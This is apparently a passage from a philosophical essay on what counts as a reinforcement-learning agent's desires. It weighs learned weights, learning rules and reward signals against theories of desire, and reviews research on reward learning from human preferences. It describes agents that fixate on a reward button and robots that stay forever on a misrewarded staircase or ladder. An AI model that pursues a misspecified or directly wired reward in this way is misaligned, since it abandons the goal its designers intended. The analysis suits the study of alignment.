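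The best argument for counting the current weights as the agent's desires is that changing them changes what the agent pursues, whatever the rule or the reward signal may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes occurrent desires, which are affecting a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which aren't. Ben may want new skates for months while rarely thinking about them. Some philosophers think that only occurrent desires are real, and they would describe Ben's standing desire as a disposition to produce desires. On a similar view of the agent, the weights are its desires, and the rule only produces them.

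The rule has a better claim when an agent looks ahead. Someone who has just drunk their fill still packs water for a walk across a desert. Suppose the water will be worth 1 when thirst returns, the effort of carrying it is worth −0.2, and we ignore discounting. An agent that judges by its current weight of 0.1 leaves the water behind, because 0.1 doesn't make up for the effort. An agent that knows how its weights will change takes it. The ordinary formula ψ·w can't represent this choice because it applies today's weights to the whole journey. The person who packs water seems to have a lasting concern with not going thirsty, which the current weight on water doesn't capture.

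A lasting desire can also affect behaviour more at some times than at others. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a person is more disposed to help a child named Cecilia when wide awake than when very sleepy, but doesn't care about her any less when sleepy. An observer who identified the desire with its momentary influence would wrongly conclude that it had weakened.

However, an agent may have no access to the rule that sets its weights. A rat can drink whenever it is dehydrated without having any idea of hydration. The body's need explains why the rat has the rule, but the rat may want only water. If serving a further need made an end instrumental, nearly everything animals want would be instrumental. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, note that biologists explain built-in desires for food and play by their indirect contribution to genetic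 fitness. Yet a child who plays wants to play for its own sake, not to have descendants. Similarly, the bell can be a final end despite its past association with food.

Parts of the rule may be learned. Rigoli reports an experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and some of them then ate until they were full. The full rats pressed the lever as often as the hungry ones when it no longer delivered food, but stopped after a few trials when it did. They apparently had to eat while full to discover that food was then worth little. The rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they lacked salt needed no such experience. The body seems to set some weights directly, while others are estimates of what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state.

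The reward signal is another candidate for the agent's final end, because it corrects the weights and nothing in the agent corrects it. The weight of 0.5 on the bell is a mistake only by comparison with the reward that the bell actually brings. Under the reward hypothesis, which Haas reports, all of an agent's goals also amount to maximising reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call this hypothesis one of three dogmas that have shaped the field, and question whether it should be a basic assumption.

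A signal can train an agent without being what the agent pursues. A button in the maze might give the agent a reward of 5 for each press. An agent that has never pressed it has a weight of 0 on doing so, and will walk past it to get water even with a perfect map of the way to the button. If the agent presses the button by accident while it is still learning, the weight rises to 2.5, and the agent will soon prefer the button to anything else in the maze. The reward signal therefore helps to predict what the agent would come to pursue with more experience. A designer could also switch off the signal and freeze the weights after training. The agent would continue to fetch water, although there would be no reward to maximise.

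Of the current weights, the rule and the reward signal, only the current weights could contain such an agent's ends. For an animal whose needs come and go, the rule explains more of its behaviour over a day. The reward signal is most useful as a standard for judging learned weights, but it is a poor guide to what an agent wants until learning has caught up with the signal.

### What theories of desire imply about the weights

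On the action-based theory, what an agent desires depends only on what it is disposed to do. The maze agent's weight on water therefore counts as a desire almost automatically, whether the agent learned the weight or received it as an instruction.

In Warren Quinn's example, Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. A designer could produce the same behaviour in a robot by giving it a single positive weight on the feature "radio on". If Radioman has no desire, having such a weight can't be sufficient for having one.

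On pleasure-based theories, desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, which Radioman lacks. To want water is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one seems to have it, and displeasure when one doesn't. Nothing in ψ·w is a feeling, so on these theories the weights aren't desires unless the agent also has feelings. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, argues that pleasure isn't essential, partly on the evidence of a study of heroin addicts in hospital. The addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that gave them no pleasure and that they rated as worthless, but they wouldn't do it for salt water. If they wanted the morphine, people can desire something that gives them no pleasure. A defender of the pleasure theory could reply that an addict's craving is a compulsion rather than a desire.

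A third family of theories identifies wanting something with believing that it is good. This fits a learned weight better than an instruction, because a learned weight is an estimate that can be wrong. But it is an estimate of reward, and the theory requires a belief about goodness. Rats raise a similar difficulty, because they seem to want to escape from cats but probably have no concept of the good. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that the thing desired only has to appear good, as something can look far away to a person who knows it is near. Their view requires less of an agent, but someone would still have to explain why a high weight makes water appear good to the agent.

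Reward-based theories disagree about the bell. On Schroeder's theory, which Nomy Arpaly shares, the agent has never wanted the bell, whatever its weights are, because getting food, not hearing the bell, drives its learning.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, identifies desire with expected reward instead. In one of Pober's examples, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. He buys one as an adult and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. According to Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he didn't want the bar. Pober finds this hard to accept, and also points out that a desire has to move someone before they get what they want, and so before they receive any reward. Like Homer, the agent on its way to the bell expects a reward, so on Pober's theory it wants the bell, at least until it learns otherwise.

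Arpaly and Schroeder considered and rejected this alternative because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. The same objection would count against treating any learned weight as a desire. Pober replies that a desire already includes a representation of what the person wants, so it is unclear why desires couldn't represent. If that is right, a learned weight can be both an estimate of reward and a desire, and premise 3 doesn't need to show that the weight isn't a belief.

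The disagreement bears on how responsible addicts are for their behaviour. Addicts' reward systems overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder infer that addictive behaviour doesn't come from what addicts want for its own sake, and that addicts are therefore less responsible for it. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is itself a desire.

Holistic theories count a state as a desire if it has enough of desire's typical effects, which include action, pleasure, attention and a tendency to think the desired thing good. The maze agent's weights affect its actions, and a designer could make them affect its attention too, by having the agent look more often at things with high weights. It is vague how many effects are enough, but that is also true for animals.

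### Reward as evidence

If a learned weight is an estimate, it might be an estimate of something other than reward. De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes this in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk about what reward corresponds to in people. In standard reinforcement learning, reward is both what corrects the agent's estimates and what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in people plays both roles.

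Reward might consist of signals from food, sex and injury, which are simple enough to be innate and to drive learning. But if these signals were also what people ultimately aimed at, love and science would be only means to them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Reward might instead consist of achieving goals that people acquire, such as their children's flourishing. But acquiring goals seems to involve learning, and learning needs a target. If that target is another acquired goal, then acquiring that goal would have needed a target too.

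De Font-Reaulx therefore treats reward signals as evidence about what the mind aims at, a quantity called basic value that it can't observe directly. Similarly, signals from the retina help us judge how far away a thing is, but the judgement is about the distance and not the retina.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each transition. The agent receives a signal o and updates its beliefs about θ. It doesn't need elaborate statistics to do this. Temporal-difference learning can reach the correct long-run values if the signal is right on average, so that

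E[o] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

for every transition. In terms of weights, suppose a drink has a basic value of 1 and produces signals of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often. An agent that averages the signals will learn a weight of 1. But suppose an apple has a basic value of 1 and a cake 0.2, while the signals are 1 for the apple and 2 for the cake. The weight on cake will approach 2, and more cake will never correct it. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example of failure, in which the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

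People can sometimes do better by reasoning. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. They have learned this without tasting anything. A Humean would say instead that the person already wanted to be healthy and has found out that the doughnut is bad for them. The example fits both accounts, so it doesn't favour de Font-Reaulx's.

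The button separates them more clearly. An agent that treats reward as its target should keep pressing once it has learned what the button does. An agent that treats reward as evidence, and knows that the button is wired directly to the signal, should leave its weight on pressing at 0, much as a person discounts a known optical illusion. The maze agent can't do this, because its rule uses every reward to correct the weights. Nothing in its design distinguishes basic value from reward, so we have little reason to say that it aims at basic value. The proposal is more plausible for people, who can regard compulsive scrolling on a phone as a waste of time even while they find it hard to stop.

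De Font-Reaulx concludes that no motivational state is terminal or instrumental outright, because every such state tracks the same quantity, expected basic value. This directly conflicts with premise 4. On this view, the thirsty agent's attraction to water and its attraction to the left turn are both estimates of basic value, and neither is a more fundamental motive than the other.

This seems to go too far. The Bellman equation still divides the value of an action into the worth of what happens now, φ·w, and the discounted worth of what comes later. Finding the passage blocked should reduce the value of the left turn without changing the worth of water. An agent that couldn't tell these apart would keep making bad choices whenever routes changed. The proposal does undermine the idea that the weights are beyond correction. On this view, water is an end in that the agent doesn't value it for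 its consequences, but evidence could still show that the agent values it too much.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that controls motivation in proportion to its size. This quantity doesn't have to exist in the world. We can make sense of Kurt, an imaginary man who tries to maximise holiness, even if nothing is holy. But it is then unclear what would make one of Kurt's estimates more accurate than another, and de Font-Reaulx leaves that question open.

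### Inferring the weights from choices

An observer who can't inspect an agent's weights has to infer them from its choices, and may mistake a means for an end, as could happen with Miriam's vaccine. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an assistant sees Alice pick vegetables over ice cream. It should cook more vegetables if she prefers their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she chose the vegetables only for her health.

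A common way to train AI systems is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and find the rewards that best explain their answers. The standard method assumes that people compare only the total reward within each clip. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, the method counts some of that expected future as reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips show single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward is the person's value function plus a constant. In that case, the method treats everything the person values as a means as if they valued it for its own sake.

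Even a small confusion of this kind can make an agent perform very badly. Suppose a robot needs 15 steps on average to get out of a lobby, then spends one step on a staircase, where the reward is −1, and one step at a goal, where the reward is 20. It then returns to the lobby. Repeating this loop earns 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 a step. If the learned reward for the staircase is 2 instead of −1, the loop appears to earn 22/17, or about 1.29 a step, while standing on the staircase appears to earn 2. The robot therefore stays on the staircase forever, where its true reward is −1 a step. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in a world with this structure, any fixed degree of confusion has this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also describe an agent trained on learned rewards to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which climbed to the top of a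 ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

An earlier paper offers a way to separate goals from beliefs. In Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, the score of a clip is the reward within it plus the value that the person assigns to the state where it ends:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the final state, and V reflects the person's beliefs about what will follow. The beliefs don't have to be true. Suppose two people want a robot to reach treasure on the far right of a grid. Clip A has a total reward of −1 and ends at the left edge, and clip B has a total reward of −2 and ends nearer the treasure, at a place that both people value at 7. One of them thinks that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, so she values the left edge at 9. For her, A scores 8 and B scores 5. The other thinks the left edge is a dead end and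 values it at 4, so for him A scores 3 and B scores 5. She prefers A and he prefers B, although they have the same goal.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that such choices can reveal the goal if some reward function expresses the person's long-run preferences, and if the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Under these assumptions, if functions r and V together reproduce all the person's preferences between clips, r must express the person's long-run preferences. A rival method, which assumes that people judge each step against the best available step, requires their beliefs to be correct. If it learned from the person who thinks the grid wraps round, it could infer that she finds the left edge rewarding.

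The test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid of 25 squares. One believed that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered nearly the same reward function from each person's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because V is then the same for both and cancels out.

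The simulated people chose by the formula that the method assumes, so the test shows that the method works when the formula is right, but not that real people follow it. The proof also assumes that the person's goals take the form of a reward function, so it can't show that people have final ends of this kind. Within those limits, the proof answers one worry about premise 4 by showing that two people's choices can still reveal the end they share when they disagree completely about what leads to what.

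Even this method needs clips in which the possible ends occur separately. If the bell sounded at every meal in every clip, a person who cared only about the food and a person who cared only about the bell would make the same choices.
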